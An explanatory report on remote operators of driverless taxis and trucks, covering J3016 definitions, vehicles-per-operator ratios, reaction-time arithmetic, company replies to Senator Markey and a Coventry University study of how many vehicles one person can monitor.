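# One remote operator for many driverless vehicles: ratios, reaction times and overseas staff

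## What remote operators of driverless vehicles do

Companies that run driverless taxis, shuttles and trucks on public roads keep people at desks, sometimes in another city or country, who can look through a vehicle's cameras and send it instructions. In the widest sense, a remote operator is anyone who watches, advises or moves a driverless vehicle from a distance. Companies have different names for the job, such as "remote assistance specialists" at Aurora and "TeleGuidance tacticians" at Zoox, and these names don't reliably show what the duties are.

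A driverless taxi may stop because it detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. It sends a request to an operations centre, where an operator looks at the camera images, recognises an empty bag and tells the taxi to proceed. The taxi then drives over the bag. This case is based on an example in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers usually call J3016. SAE International, an engineering society, wrote this edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and companies and regulators take much of their vocabulary from the standard.

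The taxi's automated driving system drove before and after the stop, and the operator in this case did not drive. J3016 defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that can together perform the whole dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and recognising what is on the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or horn. It does not include choosing a destination or a departure time. A dispatcher who sends a taxi to the airport is therefore not driving it, and neither is an operator who identifies a bag.

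At Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, even an operator's instruction to proceed is only a suggestion. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explained to US Senator Edward Markey that the truck acts on it only if its own system can find a safe way to do so. Six other companies, including the driverless taxi developer Motional, answered the same questions from Markey in February and March 2026. According to Motional's reply, a vehicle that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point stops safely and sends the operator a request with a proposed plan. The operator approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two successive lane changes to get around a blocked area. The automated driving system checks the surroundings again when the vehicle is about to move off, and the vehicle stays where it is if something has entered the path.

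According to Waymo's reply, its system resolves the great majority of requests by itself before an operator answers. At Motional, unusual static obstacles, such as the empty bag, accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by early 2026.

If a remote operator does not answer, or the answer does not help, the vehicle needs to reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. One example is a vehicle parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. The definition also covers a stop in the current path of travel, even if that blocks a lane, because how far a vehicle can get depends on what has failed and on the road around it.

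At Level 4 of J3016's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5, the automated driving system must be able to reach this condition without human help. Aurora therefore requires that its truck remain safe if an operator doesn't respond for any reason. The truck would pull off the freeway on its own. If nobody can solve a Motional vehicle's problem remotely, the vehicle stays where it is, and the company may send someone out to it.

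### Assistance, driving and monitoring

The operator who identified the bag was giving remote assistance. J3016 defines this as "event-driven" information or advice that a remote person gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when its system meets a situation it cannot manage. The help may include a new goal or a new path around roadworks, as long as the automated driving system still performs the entire dynamic driving task.

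In event-driven assistance, the vehicle's own system must detect that something is wrong and send a request; until then, the operator need not be watching that vehicle. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of companies that develop such vehicles, based its best practice on remote assistance on the same idea. AVSC (2023) called the conditions that prompt a request "triggers" and described the help as guidance without direct control of the vehicle. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* retells one of the consortium's examples, in which construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary lines on the road lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle may not normally drive. The system sends an operator its sensor data and a request for confirmation. Once the operator confirms, the vehicle follows the lines around the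 works.

Under the consortium's scheme, the operator is not supposed to spot a danger and step in. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that this becomes a safety problem when a vehicle is confused and its system does not detect it. In that case the vehicle sends no request, so no operator checks on it.

One remote operator can serve many vehicles, but only one at a time. A Waymo operator answers a request, usually within seconds, then returns to a general pool and takes the next request from any vehicle. The number of vehicles a pool can support depends on how often they need help and how long each answer takes, not on how many video feeds a person can watch at once.

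In remote driving, by contrast, a person at a distance performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, or takes over when the automated system has failed or has left the conditions it was designed for. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave an example in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A double-parked car blocks a driverless vehicle's lane, and the only way past is across a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. Steering the vehicle around the car with a joystick is remote driving, whereas sending instructions for the vehicle to carry out by itself is remote assistance.

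Wendling added that a vehicle is Level 3 if the remote operator drives it with a joystick, and Level 4 if the operator sends it instructions. J3016 is less strict. One of its examples is a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down on a campus and parks at the roadside, after which a remote driver drives it back to its yard. So a company that claims Level 4 may still have operators who sometimes drive.

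The remote driver has to watch the road and respond to it, as a driver in the seat would, and has authority to overrule the automated system's steering and speed. J3016 defines a driver as someone who performs the task "for a particular vehicle", which in practice means one vehicle at a time, though not necessarily the same one for a whole shift. Tesla's reply to Markey describes operators who act as assistants for most of the day, waiting for help requests and mostly giving advice. As a last resort, they may briefly become drivers by taking direct control, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph.

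The last term, remote monitoring, is the least settled. Here it means continuously watching one or more vehicles to notice when a person is needed. J3016 has no entry for it, only a general definition of "monitor", but the standard distinguishes monitoring from receptivity. A person who hears a telephone ring is receptive, but has not necessarily been monitoring the telephone. An operator in a request pool is receptive in the same way, while an operator who watches a wall of video feeds for signs of trouble is monitoring.

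When a remote operator monitors a vehicle, the automated system drives, but the operator is responsible for noticing trouble. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, calls this person a supervisor, who must step in "even if the vehicle does not ask for help" and may have a replica steering wheel or only a stop button. It is physically easy to put several vehicles in front of one supervisor, but the supervisor may not be able to attend to them all. No definition sets the number of vehicles per supervisor.

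The consortium treats monitoring and assistance as separate functions. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists the seven functions the consortium distinguishes. Four concern the vehicle (remote driving, remote monitoring, dispatching and remote assistance), and three concern people (customer support, dealings with police or firefighters, and support for other road users). Koopman disputes that the line between advice and driving is as clean as the industry claims. Other bodies define monitoring differently. Australia's National Transport Commission, in *Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024), describes remote monitoring as oversight of a vehicle's condition, occupants and cargo, which sounds closer to fleet management than to watching the road. Britain's national standards body, BSI (2023), classes monitoring the driving environment from afar, ready for immediate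 and safety-critical intervention, as remote driving, so an operator who watches six vehicles, ready to stop any of them, is driving all six under that definition.

International work has not settled the definitions. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, from the United Nations body that drafts vehicle regulations, records a proposal to replace a passage in which a working group acknowledged that it had reached no consensus on them. Companies also use the terms loosely. In its reply to Markey, Zoox says that its staff monitor the fleet, and in the next sentence that they are not involved until a request arrives. The second description fits this report's definition of remote assistance. When a company claims "monitoring", it helps to check whether the person or the vehicle has to flag a problem.

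### Why published ratios rarely compare

A company, a regulator or a newspaper may state how many vehicles one operator covers. Before comparing two such numbers, a reader needs to know which operators and vehicles each source counted.

Imagine a company that owns 240 driverless taxis. At six o'clock on a Friday evening 160 of them are on the road, and the other 80 are charging, in the wash or under repair. The company employs 50 remote operators, of whom ten are on duty. Eight of the ten each watch a screen that shows 20 taxis; the remaining two answer requests. Nothing about this operation is ambiguous, and yet it yields four ratios:

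| What the company divides | Calculation | Vehicles to one person |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on the road by operators employed | 160 ÷ 50 | 3.2 |
| Vehicles on the road by operators on duty | 160 ÷ 10 | 16 |
| Vehicles on one operator's screen | 20 | 20 |
| Vehicles owned by operators on duty | 240 ÷ 10 | 24 |

The highest figure is seven and a half times the lowest. A company will tend to cite the bottom row to show investors how little labour it needs, and may cite the top row to reassure a city council. The most useful figure for judging workload is 16, because it is the number of vehicles in service divided by the number of operators on duty at the same moment. From here on, "vehicles per operator" means this ratio, unless a source counts differently.

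Companies employ more remote operators than they have on duty at any one time, mostly because operators work in shifts. Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts around the clock, alternating between four days on with three off and three days on with four off. They average 42 hours of a 168-hour week, so Aurora needs four people to keep one desk occupied, before any allowance for holidays, illness or training. A service that runs only in the daytime needs far fewer people per desk. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, most operators work from 9:45 in the morning to 6 in the evening, with 80 minutes of breaks. About one in six of the operators counted as on duty during that shift may therefore be away from the screen at any moment.

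The number of vehicles varies just as much. A taxi fleet that is busy on Friday evening may be mostly parked at four in the morning, and a company that cuts its night shift by less than its traffic will report a lower ratio at night even if nobody works differently. Some published figures mix the two kinds of count. Waymo, for example, told Markey that it had a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty, but withheld its actual ratio as confidential. Dividing one number by the other would repeat the calculation in the bottom row of the table, because nobody outside the company knows how many of the 3,000 vehicles were on the road.

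The number of vehicles per operator depends on who counts as an operator. Tesla's remote staff also talk to passengers who ask for help. A company that gives those calls to a separate customer-support team can leave the team out of its count and report more vehicles per operator for the same amount of human work. The workload also differs between monitoring twenty vehicles on a screen and responding to requests from twenty vehicles, even though the ratio is the same. May Mobility made a related complaint about the rate of remote sessions. The company wrote to Markey that such figures are not comparable and could mislead because they are not standardised, and it gave none.

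A remote driver can control only one vehicle at a time. The definitions set no such limit for monitoring or assistance, so the number of vehicles per person has to come from experiments, calculations and experience. An assistant whose vehicle has already stopped safely can take some seconds to respond, though this delays the passenger and may hold up traffic behind. A remote driver, or a monitor with a stop button, must react within the time the hazard allows. Six of the seven companies that replied to Markey said that the people who assist their vehicles in the United States also work there, while Waymo keeps about half of its agents in the Philippines. The National Transport Commission has asked whether Australia should require operators to work inside the country, because distance can slow the signal and put operators beyond the reach of Australian investigators.

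## Reaction time for airline pilots, drone pilots and remote operators

Remote operators' reaction times are usually compared with those in aviation, because airline pilots have supervised automated systems for decades and investigators have timed some of those systems' failures. Airline pilots usually have more time to react than car drivers, although the crew of Air France flight 447 had four minutes and did not prevent a crash. Drone pilots are more like remote operators because they also work away from the machine and may be responsible for several at once.

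### Airline pilots and car drivers

Airliners carry a warning system called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). If another aircraft is likely to pass too close, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as to climb or descend. According to *TM 1-1510-225-10*, an aircraft operator's manual, at 1,000 to 2,350 feet above the ground the instruction comes 15 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. The interval grows with altitude, to 25 seconds between 5,000 and 10,000 feet and 35 seconds above 20,000 feet.

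Pilots are not supposed to spend those seconds on analysis. Flight Safety Foundation quotes US guidance that an "immediate and correct crew response" is essential, and that a crew that doesn't respond effectively takes responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart. TCAS calculates where the other aircraft is heading and gives the pilots an instruction, so they don't have to interpret a scene. The wording of the instruction can also slow their response. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains in a booklet on version 7.1 of the system that "Level-Off, Level-Off" replaced "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" to make it clearer that pilots had to reduce their rate of climb or descent.

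Pilots can take far longer to understand a failure that comes without a clear instruction. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising at about 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with two copilots at the controls and the captain out of the cockpit. The French accident investigation bureau, BEA, later reconstructed what happened from the flight recorders. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 to 60 knots. Eleven seconds later, one of the pilots said they had lost the speeds.

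The crew noticed the fault quickly, and the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But the pilot who was flying had raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and slowed. A stall warning began at 2:10:51 and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot kept making nose-up inputs, although recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell. The recordings stopped at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

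The two copilots had 6,547 and 2,936 flying hours, and both had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the previous training season. The captain's situation was closer to a remote operator's, because he came back into the cockpit about 97 seconds after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. Within seconds, all the recorded speeds became invalid. He had 2 minutes and 46 seconds left to work out what the other two had been dealing with. We can't infer from one accident how long pilots usually need, but this crew noticed the fault within seconds and still didn't recover in the minutes that followed.

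Casner, Hutchins and Norman (2016) argued in *The challenges of partially automated driving* that drivers of partly automated cars often have a second or less to respond, while pilots usually have longer. Much of the difference comes from altitude. In a later summary, Norman noted that an airliner cruises five or six miles up, so its pilots can take minutes to work out a problem, and studies show that they sometimes do. A car at 60 mph covers roughly 90 feet every second. Norman estimated that a driver needs at least 10 seconds to notice an anomaly and understand it, by which time the car has gone about 900 feet. Drivers also have much less training than pilots.

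During take-off and landing, however, an airline crew may have only seconds to react. TCAS also helps less then, because it issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet when the aircraft is descending or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing, according to the operator's manual. A driver who can see roadworks several hundred metres ahead, by contrast, has time to think. The time available depends on the machine's speed and its distance from anything it could hit.

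The vehicle has often slowed down or stopped before a remote assistant receives the question. Motional told Markey that its operators typically deal with vehicles that are stationary or moving very slowly. A remote monitor who must step in while the vehicle is moving at traffic speed is in much the same position as the driver of a partly automated car, but without the view from the driver's seat.

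### Drone pilots with several aircraft

Whether one pilot can look after several drones depends largely on what the others do while the pilot is busy with one. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *FleetScape* with a simulated building inspection. Six experienced drone pilots managed fleets of up to 15 drones while wearing headsets that showed a three-dimensional miniature of the site.

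The drones followed waypoints planned in advance and mostly flew themselves. A pilot could fly only one drone at a time by hand, through its camera. Meanwhile, the others continued the inspection and resolved conflicts between their routes. If something critical happened, they could return home or hold their position until the pilot was free.

The pilots could control and supervise 5 to 10 drones while keeping their situation awareness (knowing what was around the drones, what it meant and what was likely to happen next). With larger fleets, their mental load increased and they began to react to exceptions instead of following every drone, a shift from remote monitoring towards something like remote assistance.

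Concentrating on one drone also made it harder to keep track of the rest. In an early version of the interface, the display automatically zoomed in on the drone the pilot selected and followed it. This got pilots into position faster, but they reported that it disrupted their awareness of the wider mission. The designers replaced it with a gentler zoom. A remote operator who opens one taxi's camera feed while responsible for nine others would face the same difficulty.

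A simulator study of six people isn't enough for a regulator to decide how many aircraft to allow per pilot. The regulator would also need evidence about lost radio links, other air traffic and people on the ground. The result of 5 to 10 aircraft per pilot depended on conditions that city streets lack. The drones flew in a mapped space with planned boundaries, avoided one another automatically, and had a safe default action if a pilot was busy. A driverless taxi shares the street with pedestrians and drivers whose routes aren't planned in advance. Its nearest equivalent to hovering is stopping, which may not be safe in a traffic lane with a bus behind it.

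### From the camera picture to the command

A remote operator's reaction to a hazard has five steps. The camera picture reaches the operator, who notices the problem, understands the scene and decides what to do, and the command then travels back to the vehicle. The vehicle keeps moving during all five steps unless its own system slows it down. At 30 mph, it travels 13.4 metres for every second that passes before the command arrives.

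Companies have given figures for the two transmission steps. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on the companies' replies and on follow-up questions, puts Motional's delay at 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator and 80 milliseconds in the other direction. The human times in the table are assumptions for an operator who was not already looking at this vehicle:

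| Step | Time | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the operator | 0.3 s | 4.0 m |
| The operator notices the problem | 1 s | 13.4 m |
| The operator understands the scene | 5 s | 67.0 m |
| The operator decides what to do | 1 s | 13.4 m |
| The command reaches the vehicle | 0.08 s | 1.1 m |
| Total | 7.38 s | 98.9 m |

The vehicle then still has to brake. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, adds another 13 metres, for a total of about 112 metres. An automated driving system that reacted in half a second, with the same brakes, would stop the vehicle in about 20 metres, so it could stop in time for a pedestrian who stepped out 30 metres ahead. The operator's command would arrive when the vehicle was already almost 70 metres past the pedestrian.

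The five seconds for understanding the scene make up most of the total and are the least certain figure in the table. Norman estimates that a driver needs at least 10 seconds to both notice and understand. If this took 10 seconds instead of the six assumed here, the vehicle would travel about 152 metres before the command arrived.

A remote operator may need longer still. According to the paper *Updating our understanding of situation awareness*, remote operators who take charge of a vehicle have little prior awareness of the situation and only second-hand information from the scene, so their situation awareness is likely to be poorer and to take longer to develop. This expectation is based on reasoning, not on measured takeover times.

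Waymo told Markey that the average time between a request and the delivery of advice, including transmission in both directions, is "a matter of seconds". Waymo measures how long its agents take to handle requests, and Motional measures how long its agents take to connect to a vehicle and resolve the problem, but neither gave Markey the figures. Even a precise average would be a poor guide to collision avoidance, because the slowest responses are the dangerous ones.

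Transmission accounts for only 5 of the 99 metres in the table, or about 5%. Markey and the companies disagree about how much latency matters. Markey's office argued that in a sudden danger "every second — or millisecond — counts", and cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

This concern is reasonable for remote driving. A remote driver who has been following one vehicle doesn't need the five seconds of orientation, so the total falls to about 2.4 seconds, or 32 metres, and transmission makes up 16% of it. The driver also steers continuously, so the delay affects every correction. An assistant who is new to the scene loses much more time to understanding it than to network delay. Markey's office acknowledged that no research or federal standard has identified a delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

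Companies that let remote operators move a vehicle compensate for the time operators need to orient themselves and react by keeping its speed very low. At 10 mph, the limit Tesla sets for direct remote control, a vehicle would travel 22 metres during five seconds of orientation, compared with 67 metres at 30 mph. In its reply to Markey, Tesla adds that such control can begin only from a standstill, after checks on the connection and the vehicle's condition.

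Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped vehicle out of a lane and onto the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained operator can prompt the vehicle to move forward a short distance at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. At that speed, the vehicle travels about 4.5 metres in five seconds. When Waymo replied to Markey in February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Whether collision avoidance has to stay with the vehicle

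The figures suggest that a person who covers many cars cannot be responsible for avoiding collisions, so the vehicle must be. The first claim is fairly secure. Suppose a monitor cycles through ten video feeds, looking at each for one second. A hazard appearing at a random moment will go unseen for about four seconds on average, and for up to nine. At 30 mph, a car travels 54 metres in four seconds, and the monitor hasn't yet started to interpret the scene. An assistant who is busy with one vehicle's request causes a similar wait for the next.

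Better automation doesn't make the monitor's job easier. An interviewee named Hart told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that automation needs to be very reliable before it goes on the street, but "humans are not good monitors of very reliable systems". If a vehicle needs help once in several thousand miles, its monitor will see almost nothing happen for most of a shift and then have to react immediately.

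A vehicle can often stop faster than a person can take over. Koopman told the same magazine that if a person needs a minute or more to get back into the situation, and the vehicle needs only 10 seconds to pull over, pulling over is smarter. This works as long as the vehicle can recognise that it should stop and has somewhere safe to do so.

The companies divide the work in much the same way. Waymo told Markey that its automated driving system brakes and makes evasive manoeuvres, and that requests to operators are not designed for real-time collision avoidance. If the vehicle detects that it has been in a collision, it is designed to alert an operator in about 100 milliseconds and to pull over whether or not the operator confirms the collision. Zoox likewise told Markey that its operators don't have to respond in real time to avoid a collision.

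In remote assistance, a person decides what the vehicle should do, and the vehicle's software carries out the decision or rejects it. This reverses the roles in TCAS, where a computer decides and the pilots act. Slow human reactions are less of a problem in remote assistance because the vehicle can wait for the person's decision, while its onboard software handles whatever needs a fast response.

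The second part of the conclusion, that the duty has to lie with the vehicle, is less straightforward. Because a distant person can't brake in time, there is no human backup if the vehicle fails to brake. This is no evidence that the vehicle will brake in time, so the company needs separate evidence that its system can avoid collisions unaided.

Operators can also contribute to a collision even if preventing collisions is not their job. Koopman noted that Waymo's assistants appear to help decide what colour a traffic light is. An operator who mistakes red for green could send a vehicle into crossing traffic, and answering in two seconds rather than ten would make little difference.

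The companies respond that their vehicles check every suggestion and reject unsafe ones. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle that delayed a suggested route because it detected for itself that a cyclist was about to enter it. The check is weaker when the operator is wrong about something the vehicle could not determine with confidence. A vehicle that could reliably check the operator's answer about the light would have had less need for help. Markey's office also doubts that vehicles always reject bad advice, and cites a federal investigation of a Waymo vehicle that passed a stopped school bus after an operator gave it incorrect information.

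Koopman goes further and says that the industry uses its account of remote assistance to "dodge accountability for prematurely removing safety drivers". The objection has some force, because saying "the vehicle is responsible" can leave nobody responsible. A vehicle can't answer to a court or a regulator, so in practice the company that puts it on the road has to bear the duty to avoid collisions. The operator still has a duty to answer carefully, and the company has a duty to give operators enough time and information to do so.

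Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) asked which remote roles are appropriate in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review from Coventry University. They criticised the assumption that a remote operator can easily replace a standby driver or safety officer inside the vehicle, and noted that some commercial models propose one operator for more than 30 vehicles. They see the remote task as fundamentally different from driving in the vehicle. Delays, unreliable connections and divided attention reduce the operator's situation awareness, increase workload and make it harder to step in on time.

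Bogg and colleagues see a widening gap between what is commercially desirable and what may be operationally appropriate. They want designers and regulators to ask under what conditions remote operation should happen, as well as whether it is technically possible, and they argue that companies should limit or avoid some roles. Given the arithmetic above, the hardest role to justify is watching many vehicles at traffic speed and having to stop any of them before it crashes. Advising a vehicle that has already stopped safely, or moving a single vehicle very slowly, is easier to justify.

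### The aircraft dispatcher comparison

In its letters to the companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) compared remote operators with aircraft dispatchers, members of "a regulated profession" who work away from the aircraft. Dispatchers and the captain jointly decide on flight planning, route and altitude, and on whether the flight complies with the law. Markey thought remote operators were similar because they too influence a vehicle's movements from a distance. He wrote that it can be hard to tell the difference between operating a vehicle directly and giving its system specific directives.

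Waymo rejected the comparison. In the company's reply, Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, cited his decade as a US Navy pilot and wrote that dispatchers actively monitor a flight, plan its route around the weather and oversee its mechanical condition for the whole journey. Waymo's agents only answer requests and don't continuously monitor any vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published on the same day, calls the analogy "wrong".

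McNamara's description of his own agents is a fair objection to the comparison, but it also points to a disadvantage. A dispatcher who has followed a flight for three hours already knows the route, the weather and any technical problems when the captain calls. A Waymo agent may know nothing about a vehicle until its request appears on the screen, and so has to start the slowest step of the reaction from scratch. The delay matters little if the vehicle is parked safely, but waiting in a live traffic lane can itself create a hazard.

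Dispatchers also share decisions with a captain, whereas a Waymo agent gives advice that the automated driving system can reject. The agent therefore has less formal authority than a dispatcher. However, a captain can ask a dispatcher to explain an instruction and use experience to judge the explanation, while the driving system can only compare the agent's advice with its sensor data and software outputs.

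The comparison with dispatchers supports Waymo's position on collision avoidance. In the last 15 seconds before a collision, pilots, not dispatchers, steer aircraft away from each other, with the help of TCAS. If remote operators were like dispatchers, they too would leave immediate collision avoidance to the person or system on board.

Markey's point about regulation still holds despite Waymo's objection. His letter refers to the federal aviation rules for dispatchers, and he was concerned that remote operators influence vehicles on public roads without comparable requirements. An operator's mistake can put people at risk whether the operator follows one vehicle for an hour or helps sixty vehicles for a minute each. Influence over safety-critical decisions is therefore a reason to regulate a job, as continuous monitoring is.

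Waymo's closest match to a dispatcher is probably its Event Response Team, its most senior group of agents. Waymo says this team responds to collisions, speaks with riders and the police, collects data for regulators and arranges towing. The team may therefore stay with one incident beyond a single request, but it doesn't follow ordinary trips from start to finish.

Aurora compares its remote operators to trucking dispatchers. Interiano wrote that they give its trucks information or advice in the same way that "traditional dispatch does for human drivers today". A dispatcher might warn a driver about a closed road and leave the driving to the person in the cab. The comparison describes the limits of the operator's role well. But a human driver who reaches the closure can usually make sense of the cones and signs without help, while Aurora's truck may send a request because it needs a person's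 judgment about them.

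## The Coventry experiment: one person watching three to nine vehicles

After two decades of research, estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise still range from two to 12. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, attribute much of the disagreement to experiments that mixed watching the machines with helping them. An operator who spends three minutes on each problem can supervise fewer vehicles than one who spends ten seconds, even if both are equally good at noticing problems.

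Bogg and Birrell, of Coventry University in England, studied how many vehicles a person can watch when that is their only job. Their 24 participants watched between three and nine simulated vehicles and handed any that seemed to need help over to a separate operator. The participants did remote monitoring, but no remote assistance or remote driving.

An earlier experiment covered only the lowest numbers of vehicles. In *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles* (Shoffner and Feng, 2024), participants detected failures about as accurately with two simulated vehicles as with one, but their workload was higher.

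### The task and the display

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes an experiment in which each participant completed four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine vehicles. Participants watched a single 50-inch screen, based on a CCTV workstation and divided into equal sections, one for each vehicle. Each section showed a video of the view ahead as the vehicle drove through a simulated suburb modelled on Coventry.

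The display also showed each vehicle's condition. A text message gave the reason for a stop, such as "Stopped In Congestion", and could add that the vehicle needed help or might need it. A timer showed how long the vehicle had been stationary. The colour of the border around the video showed the system's assessment. Green meant the vehicle had not stopped, amber meant it had stopped but probably only temporarily, and red meant it might be stuck. The amber border appeared after ten seconds.

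The vehicles stopped for about 20 seconds on average. Some stops, such as a wait at traffic lights or a passenger getting out, needed no help, and the researchers called these distractors. Other stops, which they called "Call Dilemmas", were meant to prompt the participant to intervene and lasted 51 seconds on average. In these, the vehicle asked for help, stayed still after the light had turned green or the traffic ahead had moved, faced a blocked junction, or stopped for no stated reason. Each vehicle had about one Call Dilemma every ten minutes.

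When participants thought a vehicle was stuck, they assigned it to an imaginary second operator, so nobody had to work out a path around an obstacle or talk to a passenger. Bogg and Birrell measured the participants' performance, perceived workload, situation awareness and decisions about when to intervene.

### Results by number of vehicles

The table shows the findings alongside the approximate number of Call Dilemmas in each trial, calculated from an average of one per vehicle every ten minutes.

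| Vehicles watched | Call Dilemmas in 15 minutes | Average gap between them | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 200 s | Participants tended to micromanage and handed over vehicles unnecessarily |
| 5 | 7.5 | 120 s | Situation awareness was highest; monitoring was in its best range |
| 7 | 10.5 | 86 s | Monitoring was still in its best range |
| 9 | 13.5 | 67 s | Manageable temporarily, without a significant loss of performance |

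The most surprising result is that participants watching three vehicles did poorly, often misjudging which situations needed a human, even though they had fewer vehicles to watch. Coventry University's press release *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) suggests that the task was not challenging enough and may have made people over-alert.

The timer probably contributed. Across the experiment, the longer a vehicle stayed still, the more likely participants were to intervene (correlation 0.83). Someone watching three vehicles has time to see one timer climb while a passenger unloads a suitcase, but someone watching seven is more likely to be looking elsewhere, and the vehicle may have moved off by the time they look back.

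Too little work can also have the opposite effect, letting a monitor's attention drift over a long, quiet shift. A 15-minute trial with a Call Dilemma about every three minutes is unlikely to reveal this, so the experiment mainly shows the restless kind of underload.

Situation awareness peaked at five vehicles, while monitoring remained good up to seven. This may be because an operator can notice an amber border at a glance but needs longer to understand why the vehicle has stopped and whether the queue ahead is about to move. An operator dividing attention among more vehicles can therefore still spot the stopped ones after their understanding of each scene has begun to weaken.

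Picture size may have mattered too. The screen stayed the same size, so each video had a third as much area with nine vehicles as with three. The results therefore combine the effect of more vehicles with the effect of smaller pictures, and a control room with several screens might get different numbers.

Bogg and Birrell describe nine vehicles as a temporary surge that a monitor can manage. However, each fleet size had its own trial, so participants started with nine vehicles rather than moving up from five or seven partway through. In a control room, a surge might happen when a colleague takes a break and hands over four vehicles that the monitor has not been following. The experiment supports monitoring nine vehicles for 15 minutes, but it did not test such a handover.

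### "Up to five" in the press release

The press release begins by saying that one person can safely monitor "up to five" vehicles, which presents the number with the best situation awareness as a maximum. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* gives five to seven as the best range for monitoring and describes nine as acceptable for a short time. "Up to five" also implies that three vehicles would be safer still, but participants with three made more unnecessary handovers. Birrell's comment in the release, repeated by the trade publication TransportXtra, was more careful, describing five vehicles as "enough to keep operations efficient" without overwhelming the operator.

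The two accounts also disagree about performance with nine vehicles. The release says that it "dropped considerably", while the paper's abstract reports no significant degradation. The peer-reviewed paper is the better guide, because Bogg and Birrell chose their sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a small to medium effect, and so would probably have detected a considerable drop. With only 24 people, though, the average could have fallen visibly without the change being statistically significant.

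The word "safely" also needs qualifying, because the experiment did not test whether anyone can prevent a collision while watching five vehicles. Participants were looking for vehicles that had already stopped, and they took 13 seconds on average to respond, according to Coventry University. A vehicle still moving at 30 mph would travel about 174 metres in that time.

### The ten-second alert

Bogg and Birrell used the same trials to test the amber border. They expected that, without it, participants would miss more vehicles that needed intervention. In each trial, they changed one vehicle's last event so that the vehicle stood still for much longer than ten seconds without its border changing colour. For each participant, half of these changed events were Call Dilemmas and half were distractors.

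Participants intervened significantly more often without the alert, both in Call Dilemmas (p = 0.004) and in distractors of similar length (p = 0.002). The amber border therefore reduced unnecessary interventions, but it also reduced interventions that the researchers expected and might have wanted.

Bogg and Birrell explain this with two ideas from psychology. Action bias is a preference for acting over waiting. The Zeigarnik effect is the tendency of unfinished tasks, in this case a stationary vehicle, to stay on a person's mind. They suggest that the amber border eased the pressure to act because it gave participants the impression that the vehicle's system had registered the stop.

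A simpler possibility is that participants reasonably suspected a fault and called for help. They had learned that a green border meant the vehicle had not stopped, so the display contradicted itself if the border stayed green while the timer counted past 30 seconds. The changed events also always came at the end of a vehicle's sequence, when participants may have been more tired or more used to the task. A repeat of the experiment could place the changed events at random and tell some participants in advance that there would be no amber border.

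The text messages influenced participants more than the timer or the border did. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested intervention and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. They made most of their mistakes when the messages left them uncertain. Passenger pick-ups and drop-offs accounted for 53.7% of all unnecessary interventions, compared with 22.4% for traffic lights, 17.4% for congestion and 6.4% for pedestrians on the road. The passenger stops were also the longest, at about 45 seconds. One participant said that a deliberate stop began to look like a malfunction as time passed without further information. Others suggested a camera inside the vehicle or updates on the passengers' progress.

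Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a confirming message when a stop is going as expected, and no message when its system is unsure. Although they don't mention it, this would help if the messaging system broke down, because the silence would prompt the monitor to check the vehicle.

The 92% and 94% figures also raise doubts about how much a monitor adds, because participants largely followed the vehicles' own assessments. The main reason to watch a vehicle continuously is that it may be in trouble without detecting it, which is the case that worries Koopman. The 94% appears to include both ordinary stops and Call Dilemmas in which the vehicle didn't request help, so it doesn't measure how often participants noticed that a vehicle needed help it hadn't requested.

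### The ROADS study: several requests at once

An operator who only answers requests doesn't have to divide attention among moving vehicles, but several requests may arrive at once. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, studied this with 23 participants. ROADS, short for Remote Operation Automated Driving Suite, is their simulator.

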